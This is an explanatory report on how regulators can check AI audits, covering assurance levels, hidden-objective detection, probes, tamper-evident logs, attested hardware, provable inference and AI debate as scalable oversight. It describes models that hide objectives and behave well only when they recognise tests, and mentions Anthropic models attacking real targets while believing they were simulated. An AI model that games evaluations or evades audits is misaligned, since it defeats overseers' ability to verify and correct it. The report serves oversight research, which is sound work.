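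Government testers can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private evaluator may never see, but their methods may also be secret. In August 2026 the White House went over its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it (Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). This let the developers prepare for the tests without giving outside experts a way to judge whether the tests were any good.

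### Four levels of assurance

Governments that order or accept an audit have to decide how thorough it should be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in what the auditor sees and how much it takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
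| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records and interviews | That its samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Negligence, cherry-picked results and staff who don't follow the policy | Long-running concealment, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring, collusion among several parties and tampered chips |
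| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, the hardware itself and sites inspected at short notice | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit might take a few weeks and cost $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 would take months and cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels could cost several million a year. These are rough guesses. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but they suggested AAL-4 for purposes such as checking that the US and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

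The evaluator in the invented example, which had six weeks, the developer's report and 100 transcripts, worked at roughly AAL-1. It took on trust that the search tool caught 90% of violations. An AAL-2 auditor could check this by reading transcripts that the tool had not flagged. If the tool missed only 10% of violations, about 4 of the 39,400 unflagged transcripts would contain one, but if it missed half, about 36 would. An auditor who read 3,000 of them at random would probably find none in the first case and about three in the second. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. But if the developer had deleted the worst transcripts before handing over the logs, the auditor would probably never find out. Catching that would require the continuous access of AAL-3.

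AAL-3 auditors must also get their money from someone other than the company they audit. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, so the audits can't exceed AAL-2 unless someone else pays. They need not reach even AAL-1, because the companies haven't agreed on any level.

An audit can also be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and an internal research model with much wider permissions, and an auditor who sees only the first will be too reassured. A system can also become more dangerous after an audit if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors". They want audits to cover the whole company, and each conclusion to lapse when the facts it rests on change. An Article 92 evaluation of a single model would be prone to such errors.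 An accord audit of a company's controls would be less prone to them, but might not test the models.

### Why questioning a model is not enough

An auditor with "black-box" access can send a model questions and read its answers, but can't see how the model produces them. This is often enough to prove that a model can do something, such as write a working cyberattack. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because another team might have found a better prompt or given the model better tools. Auditors who want to know the worst a model could do also need a version without its safeguards, which the public interface doesn't offer.

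Black-box tests are weakest against a model that can detect when it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides an objective throughout its evaluation leaves the same record as a model without one. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and all of them recognise tests and behave well in them. Every model passes, so the chance that a passing model has a hidden objective is still 10%, however many tests the auditor runs. If only half of these models recognise the tests and the auditor catches the rest, that chance falls to 5.3%, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce it further.

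A developer could also connect the auditor to a safer version of the model than the one customers use, by mistake or on purpose. AAL-2 auditors would check for this by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' answers.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much deeper access helps. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams had several advantages at once, so the result doesn't show that looking inside the model was decisive. The study also used only one model, with an objective that the researchers had planted.

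An auditor can look inside a model with a linear probe, a simple statistical test that searches the model's internal activity for signs of something such as deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be deceptive. An auditor could therefore use such a probe to decide which answers to study, but not as proof of deception.

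### Twenty-one sets of rules compared with evaluators' access

Seth and Sankarapu asked whether evaluators have the access that governments' rules presuppose. They listed 21 laws, voluntary codes and other instruments from at least 13 jurisdictions. For each, they identified what it requires developers to document or test, what must be true of a model for that to be meaningful, and what evidence it accepts. They then rated the access this evidence assumes on a five-step scale:

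1. questioning the model
2. reading documents about it
3. seeing some of its internals
4. full access to its weights and training
5. checking by a state with special powers

They compared this with the access that four evaluators (METR, the UK's institute, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument was rated green if that access was enough, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if it needed access that evaluators don't have at scale.

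No instrument was fully green. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of software tests with a questionnaire, did best, with a mixed green and amber rating. Outsiders can test most of its claims by using the AI system, such as claims about how the system's errors differ between groups of people. Sixteen instruments were amber, and three were red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. One, a United Nations resolution, had no rating.

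The table's ratings are less reliable than they appear. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They refer to four red rows in the text, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. They also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A more basic problem is that the ratings don't follow the paper's own definition. The paper says that SB 53 accepts evidence from questioning a model and reading documents, which evaluators can already do, so by that definition it should be green. The paper rates it red because such evidence can't prove that a model has no hidden objectives. But SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, not to prove this. South Korea's AI law has the same access rating as SB 53 but is rated amber.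 The scale is also awkward, because documents and model access are different kinds of evidence, and the fifth step describes who is checking rather than what they see.

The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which country has the best rules. Its main argument doesn't depend on the colours, because black-box tests can't rule out a hidden objective under any law. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws separate claims that such tests can settle from claims that a hidden property is absent, and require stronger evidence for the latter. They also want evaluators to publish the result of every attempt to reproduce a developer's evidence, including failed ones.

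A regulator could avoid some of these questions by assuming that the model has a hidden objective and asking whether the developer's monitoring and restrictions would still prevent serious harm. An auditor can test this by having people, or another AI, try to defeat the controls. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this approach is useful but note that it limits risk only as long as the controls work.

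### An auditor of auditors

An overseer who can't judge an audit could rely on someone who inspects auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a non-profit that sets standards for auditors of frontier AI, subject to final government approval. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

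Its inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, or give several auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions. To keep AI companies and auditors from controlling the body, many of its board members would come from outside both industries. Several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single government controlled it.

The PCAOB's record suggests that such inspections find real problems. In 2023 its inspectors judged that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The inspectors choose many audits based on risk, so the share among all audits is probably lower. The figures also show that more than twenty years of inspections have not made auditors consistently careful.

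Inspectors can be compromised too. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after learning which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG helped obtain the confidential lists. AI evaluation is a much smaller field than auditing, and people move easily between developers, evaluators and government, so an inspection body would need strict rules on who knows its plans and where those people may work next.

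There would also be few audits. If each of the six companies in the White House accord commissioned one a year, the body could inspect them all, but it would need many years of results to learn which auditors were reliable. Repeating all six at AAL-2 would cost at least $6 million a year, at $1 million or more per audit. This is a small sum compared with what the companies spend on AI, but the body would need enough qualified people who had not worked on the original audits.

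A body that audits the auditors is one more intermediary the overseer has to trust. It is still worth having if it reads the auditors' files, because an overseer who can't assess one audit is even less able to compare the work of several auditors. It would add little if it only checked that auditors had the right certificates.

### Public and private evaluators

Private evaluators can specialise, try out competing methods and hire quickly. Brundage and colleagues favour a large role for them, partly so that society doesn't depend entirely on governments having enough expertise. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or could sell audits, so they have an interest similar to Desai's. Private evaluators' main weakness is that they depend on developers for access and often for money.

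A public evaluator can have a secure budget and, if legislators agree, a legal right to enter a company, but it also answers to politicians. A government can change what its evaluators study much faster than it can repeal a law. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI *Security* Institute in early 2025, and that the US government replaced its own safety institute later that year with one without "safety" in its name. Each change had its own causes, and a new name doesn't prove that the testers do worse work.

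Using both the developer's evaluator and an independent expert would give an overseer some protection, provided that the two don't share people and methods. There are so few specialists that a regulator looking for an independent expert may end up with the organisation the developer already used, which would probably miss the same faults again.

### What a regulator has to know to buy expertise

In *Sharing Power* (1993), the political scientist Donald Kettl asked whether a government that contracts out its work can still be a "smart buyer", one that knows what it wants, whom to hire and what it has received. An AI regulator needs its own expertise to know each of these things. To use Article 92, for example, the Commission's staff have to specify which parts of a model the experts need and how fast the interface must run. If they ask only for an API when the question is about hidden objectives,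 even excellent experts may be unable to answer it.

Staff also need to know enough to question the result, as financial auditors must when they hire specialists. Otherwise staff will depend on the people they oversee to tell them what to look at, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

A regulator with a small team can check some of an evaluator's work by repeating it. If an evaluator reports 50 tests and has invented the results of 10, a regulator that reruns 10 tests at random has a 92% chance of picking at least one invented result. Rerunning only five would still give a 69% chance. The regulator would need access to the model and people who can run the tests, but far fewer people than it would take to design and carry out all 50.

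A regulator needs a few people who could have designed the evaluation themselves, because rerunning tests won't reveal that they were the wrong tests. It can't keep such people if they only manage contracts, and they need to run some evaluations of their own to keep up with new models. The UK's institute has hired such people, but most countries probably can't attract as many. A smaller country could share a team with others or rely on another government's tests, but it would still need someone who can read the results and ask what the testers accepted without checking.

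## Can evidence be checked without being disclosed?

A regulator's experts cannot rerun a test if the developer won't give them the model, but cryptography offers ways to check some facts about private files without reading them. An overseer's staff can then verify part of the evidence themselves instead of trusting it. They can only check fairly narrow facts, such as whether anyone has altered a log or whether a particular model produced a particular answer.

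### Committing to the logs

The evaluator in the invented chain received 100 of the developer's 40,000 transcripts, but could not tell whether the developer had first deleted the worst ones. A cryptographic commitment would make such deletions detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or find a second file with the same fingerprint.

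1. As each test ends, the developer's system fingerprints the transcript together with a random number. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short record, such as "no violation", and see whether the fingerprint of the guess matched.
2. The system joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, the "root", represents all the transcripts.
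3. The developer sends the root and the number of transcripts to an outside witness, who dates and publishes them.
4. The evaluator then picks 100 transcript numbers at random. The developer hands over those transcripts, each with up to 16 other fingerprints that connect it to the root.

The evaluator recalculates the root from each transcript. If the developer has changed a transcript since the commitment, the result will not match, and if the developer has deleted one, it will have nothing to hand over. The other 39,900 transcripts stay private. The method requires little data or computation, because 16 fingerprints take up about 500 bytes and a laptop could process the whole archive in minutes.

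Ghanem and Al-Bander add a check that each new root of a growing log extends the previous one. They borrow this from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Everyone sees the same published roots, so the developer also can't show one log to the regulator and another to its insurer.

The overseer still has to trust the witness not to help the developer backdate a root. The commitment also doesn't protect transcripts until the developer makes it, so a developer that sends a root once a month has up to a month to remove bad ones. Sending a root every few minutes shortens that period, but a developer could still commit to transcripts that were false from the start.

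### Testing inside sealed hardware

An overseer can rule out some of these fabrications by controlling how the computer runs the test. An attestation is a cryptographic or hardware-backed proof that a stated computation ran on stated inputs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for cases where the developer won't show the auditor its model, and the auditor won't show the developer its test questions because the developer might use them to cheat. The prototype relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter.

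1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. A chip signs a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the sealed environment can open them.
4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. This statement goes into a public log.
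5. When people later use the model, it runs in another sealed environment, which shuts down if the model's fingerprint doesn't match. Each reply comes with a statement linking it to the audited model.

The overseer checks the signatures and fingerprints and learns the score without seeing the model or the questions. The system also guards against honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of a model. But a single score is much less informative than the transcripts, where an expert might notice a problem the test was not designed to measure.

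The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. Sealing roughly doubled the cost, and most of the 48-fold difference from the GPU came from using slower processors. (The paper gives the overhead over GPUs as 21.7 times, but based on its prices, that is the overhead without sealing.) Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in sealing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

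They also had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed environment. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. The attestation covers only the compressed model, so a developer that released the full one would need to show that the two behave alike in the ways that matter for safety.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker. An auditor could run the same test on several makers' hardware and let readers decide whose signature to believe, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the technology company noze, Nvidia's stated protections for its H100 chip exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the test runs in the developer's own data centre, where the developer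 has physical access to the chips, so a neutral data centre would be safer.

### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. Such proofs grew out of research on interactive proofs, which has also served as a model for debate between AIs.

To produce an answer, a language model performs a very long series of additions and multiplications. In a typical proof system, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After the model has answered, the developer's software encodes the intermediate results as polynomials, which satisfy certain equations only if every step was correct. The checker tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a trillion and there are 2^128 points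 to choose from, a false calculation would pass with a probability of at most:

10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^−27

The software derives the random point from a hash of the commitments, so the developer can't choose a convenient one. It also mixes random numbers into the proof so that the published values reveal nothing about the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test results. They combined proofs of a model's outputs on a public dataset, so that anyone could confirm its claimed accuracy or fairness score while the weights stayed private. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked without exchanging messages with the prover.) Large language models still required far too much computation. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*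 put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times slower than running the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also called the computational overhead of existing proofs prohibitive.

The computation needed to prove a model's inference fell sharply in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports the main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 then proves about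 110 tokens per second, using 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took another 17.7 hours to check, according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two systems ran on different hardware, so the method may not explain all of the difference. But an overseer could hardly have used a proof that took most of a day to check.

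The new proving times are still too long for every conversation, but they seem practical for audits. If each transcript in the invented case has 20,000 tokens, and the proving time per token stays the same for longer texts, proving all 40,000 transcripts would occupy one H100 for about 84 days. Proving a random sample of 100 would take about five hours.

An overseer can use such proofs to check whether the model a developer offers to the public is the one the evaluators tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, singles out this use as feasible and commercially useful. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that regulators could check that a company's chips were running approved models. But proofs cover only the replies they accompany, so they can't rule out another model running elsewhere. The company could also change the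 filters and tools around a model without changing its weights.

The overseer also has to trust FlashProve itself. Its developers wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, partly because Claude helped build the system and its design choices can be hard to audit. But the technical paper, the Lean version and the program people run could differ, and Pogorelec notes that somebody still has to compare them by hand. The software that produces the proofs has no formal checks. A bug there shouldn't make the checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights. Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders check AI developers, so it helps that the company published the code for anyone to inspect.

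### Who could have faked the evidence?

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to the most powerful party that could not falsify it without being detected. Each grade protects against everything the grade below it does, plus one more kind of tampering.

| Grade | Type of evidence | Tampering that becomes detectable | Tampering that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An AI agent's own account of what it did | None | Anything the agent makes up |
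| 1 | Ordinary logs controlled by the provider | The agent changes its record | The operator, host or provider changes the logs |
| 2 | Signed records in a log with an outside witness | Anyone changes a record after the commitment | The provider invents a record before the commitment |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware or provable inference | The provider invents a record | An attacker breaks the hardware or the attestation system |

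An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If an auditor relies on a thousand attested transcripts and on the agent's own explanation of one of them, the grade is 0. Anthropic's models said they attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, and relying on that explanation would have the same problem. A witnessed log could prove that the models wrote it, but not that this belief was the reason for the attacks.

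Most of the invented developer's evidence would be grade 1. The EU's AI Act might not improve on that, because it requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require tampering to be detectable.

Even a very independent auditor can miss faults when the evidence is low-grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled a purchasing agent and four kinds of fault, including an operator later rewriting the agent's log. An auditor appointed by a regulator and using quite different AI software caught most faults of two kinds, but none of the other two kinds when it had only the provider's logs. It missed those because the model assumes they leave no trace in such logs, which is reasonable for a rewritten log.

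Ghanem and Al-Bander found that moving from grade 2 to grade 3 made no difference for these four faults, and mattered only when they added a provider that invents records before committing to them. An overseer therefore has good reason to demand witnessed logs almost everywhere, since they are cheap, and to pay for attested hardware or proofs where it fears that the developer might fabricate evidence. But witnessed logs can preserve personal data for longer, so Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend them only for records that the audit's conclusion depends on.

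### Authentic but incomplete records

An authentic record may still cover only part of what an overseer needs to know. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this the difference between integrity and coverage. Their example comes from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification services company. Certisyn had fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the file. For 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. The other eight were compressed files that it had cut off at the limit and then expanded.

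The fingerprint of such a file is correct, and a witness or a secure chip could confirm it. But it covers only the beginning of the file, and a better grade of evidence would not reveal that the rest was missing. Similarly, if the software logging an AI agent's hours-long task stopped at a size limit, the log could omit a violation near the end and still pass every check for tampering.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a statement of its scope: whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what the auditee or auditor left out and why. They take this idea from Hillier. Without such a statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the record covers. They keep scope separate from the grades because a record's completeness doesn't show whether it is genuine.

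A statement of scope can also be wrong. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins by its models, its staff could have honestly described the transcripts they searched as the full population, even though a set was missing. An overseer could compare the transcript count with a separate source, such as billing records or the hours the chips ran.

### Repeating a random sample

An overseer can also check an evaluator without cryptography by having a second team repeat a random sample of the evaluator's work, as in Gujarat's back-checks. The second team has to see the confidential evidence, so the developer must trust one more organisation with it, but the overseer needs to see only how many results matched.

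Suppose 5% of the findings in a long report are wrong. Each finding that the second team picks has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that all n findings it picks are right is 0.95^n. To have at least a 95% chance of meeting a wrong one, the team needs:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The team must therefore re-perform 59 findings. This number hardly depends on the report's length unless the report is short. For a report with 200 findings, 10 of them wrong, 51 would be enough. Rarer errors take much more work to find, and if only 1% of findings were wrong, the team would need to re-perform 299.

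This assumes that the second team recognises every wrong finding it repeats. If it recognised only half of them, because it made some of the same mistakes, it would need to repeat 119 findings. Even if the team confirms all 59 findings, the overseer can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 5%. In a safety report, the most important wrong finding could easily be outside the sample, so the team should also repeat the findings that the conclusion depends on most.

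If the evaluator commits to the full report before anyone draws the sample, it can't quietly correct the chosen findings afterward.

Recounting violations in stored transcripts is straightforward, but rerunning the model is harder. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a language model can give different answers to the same question even when it is set to always pick the most probable next token. Two honestly conducted runs of the invented developer's 40,000 tasks could therefore produce 34 and 46 violations. The second team should compare overall rates instead of treating every difference as an error.

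A method called *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as the model writes. Another company that runs the same model can then use them to check whether someone changed the model or the prompt, with a fraction of the computation needed to generate the text again.

### The wrong test, correctly run

Suppose the developer in the invented case used all of these methods. A witness held the root of the log, the search tool ran in attested hardware, each transcript had a proof of which model wrote it, and a second team had repeated the analysts' counts. The minister could then be confident that the tool had flagged 600 of 40,000 genuine transcripts. But the tool might miss half the real violations, and the test tasks might be much easier than the work the model would do after release. The proofs would also be valid if the model had recognised the test and behaved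 well only for that reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn of "well-attested irrelevance" when an audit is well protected but badly designed.

Someone also has to decide what a genuine result means. One violation in a thousand tasks may be acceptable for a model that drafts emails but not for one that runs a power station. Proofs might have assured the public that some of the hidden figures in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came from real records. But METR, which had seen the figures, still found much of the evidence open to several interpretations.

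## Can a weak judge reach the right answer by questioning stronger experts?

An expert who interprets genuine evidence for an overseer usually knows more than the overseer does. Goldman's novice had no control over how two such experts conducted their dispute. In scalable oversight, where the expert is an AI and the judge is weaker, researchers can design the dispute by deciding how many experts take part, what each gains by winning, and which facts the judge can look up.

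### One expert, two experts or many

The simplest arrangement is consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced it as a baseline. The expert argues for the right answer only half the time, and the judge doesn't know which half. This imitates a worst case of training AI on human feedback, where raters who can't tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true. A regulator who hears only from the developer is in a position similar to the judge's.

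Debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two equally capable AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training AIs to win debates should teach them to be honest. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

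*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI, and combines the answers, with no opponent involved. For example, someone who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design could ask about each part, and the copies could split those questions again until each concerned a fact on a single page. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions in the next round.

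Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned to solve them almost as quickly as when it was trained on the correct answers. But software split the problems into smaller ones, so the tests did not show that people can do the same with real questions.

Irving and colleagues saw an advantage in debate over amplification, because the opponent can think of the right smaller questions, while in amplification the judge has to. A minister who has never heard of the developer's search tool would not ask how many violations it misses, but a competent opponent would ask that first.

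### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving and colleagues explained the potential of debate with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can carry out only short checks. Working alone, the judge can answer only easy questions. An expert who supplies a proof lets the judge settle harder ones, since checking a proof is often easier than finding it. An opponent who can point out a flaw in the proof extends the range again, as does a reply to the opponent, and so on:

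∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question and H is the judge's short check. The formula means that the first debater has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent answers (x₁), the first debater has a reply x₂, and so on until the judge's check comes out in the first debater's favour. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, because real AIs don't play perfectly and human judges aren't algorithms.

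The original example was counting prime numbers, but the method also works for counting violations in the invented developer's 40,000 transcripts. Two AIs have read every transcript. The first says there are exactly 40 violations, and the second says there are more.

1. The first AI has to say how many of the 40 are in each half of the transcripts. It says 18 and 22, and the judge checks that these add up to 40.
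2. If the total is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong too. The second AI picks the half with 22.
3. The first AI divides that half, giving 9 and 13, and the second again picks the part it disputes.
4. After at most 16 divisions, they disagree about a single transcript. The judge reads it and decides who wins.

The judge has read one transcript, which takes ten minutes, instead of spending about 6,700 hours reading them all. If the first AI's count was right, it can answer truthfully at every step, and the second has no way to win. The judge never counts the total independently, but is confident in it because a capable opponent with every reason to find a mistake could not show one.

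This works only if the judge can recognise a violation, both AIs have read everything, and the transcripts are genuine. The early theory also assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented protocols in which the side arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing power is limited.

### Judges who could not read the story

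Irving and colleagues first tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each picture. Given random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest AI player and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the games. This rose to 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. Part of that gain came from the judge having only two digits to compare instead of ten, but the liar could also no longer switch to whichever false digit best fit the pixels.

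Michael and colleagues turned to debates between people. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and gave them hard questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed matched the story word for word.

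The judges stated a probability for each answer and could pay a small penalty for another round. Their score was:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge assigned to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who assigns 90% to the right answer loses 0.15 points, and one who assigns it 50% loses 1 point. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer loses 6.6 points, so overstating confidence risks a large loss.

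Over 413 sessions, judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. Debates were also shorter, and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In consultancies, a person arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The average score in those consultancies was −1.24, so the judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate made no clear difference, partly because GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations and at defending wrong answers.

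*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on questions from the same collection. The table shows how often the judges in both studies were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judges and experts | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
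| People judging AIs (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| People judging AIs (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AIs judging AIs (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 arguments and keeping the one that another AI rated most likely to persuade a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. If a developer's staff get better at presenting their case, they may therefore help a regulator when someone equally skilled answers them, but harm it when no one does.

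Both studies are small-scale versions of the problem of confidential evidence. The judge is in a similar position to regulatory staff who can't see the transcripts, but the staff lack the software that confirms quotations for the judge. Khan and colleagues warned that their results depend on this software, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because its expert argues for the wrong answer half the time and few real evaluators do that. A judge who always believed an expert who was right 90% of the time would do better than the judges in either study's debates. Debate is valuable when the judge has no idea how far to trust the expert, or has reason to think the expert is trying to mislead.

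### Judges who see what the experts see

Missing documents are only one reason a judge may know less than the experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for an answer picked at random. When the researchers hid an article from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but giving the judge the article worked at least as well as debate. On tasks where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

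They also let the experts choose which answer to defend, as real experts do. In consultancy, the judge was just as likely to believe an expert who had chosen the wrong answer as one who had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but also doubted a few more of the right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what makes a critic useful to a judge. A strong AI solved programming or logic problems, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged the solution. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better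 than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that people also stop checking when they think someone else has done it.

The same study found that later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit.

People who start with a false belief may need more help than this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, selecting participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing, while accuracy after consultancy was about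 50%. These judges had no confirmed quotations to rely on. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges added nothing. When AI models were the judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse.

### Training with debate

The experiments so far tested whether a judge reaches the right answer at the end of a debate. Irving and colleagues also wanted to use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. That is a much harder test for the judge, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including arguments that fool the judge.

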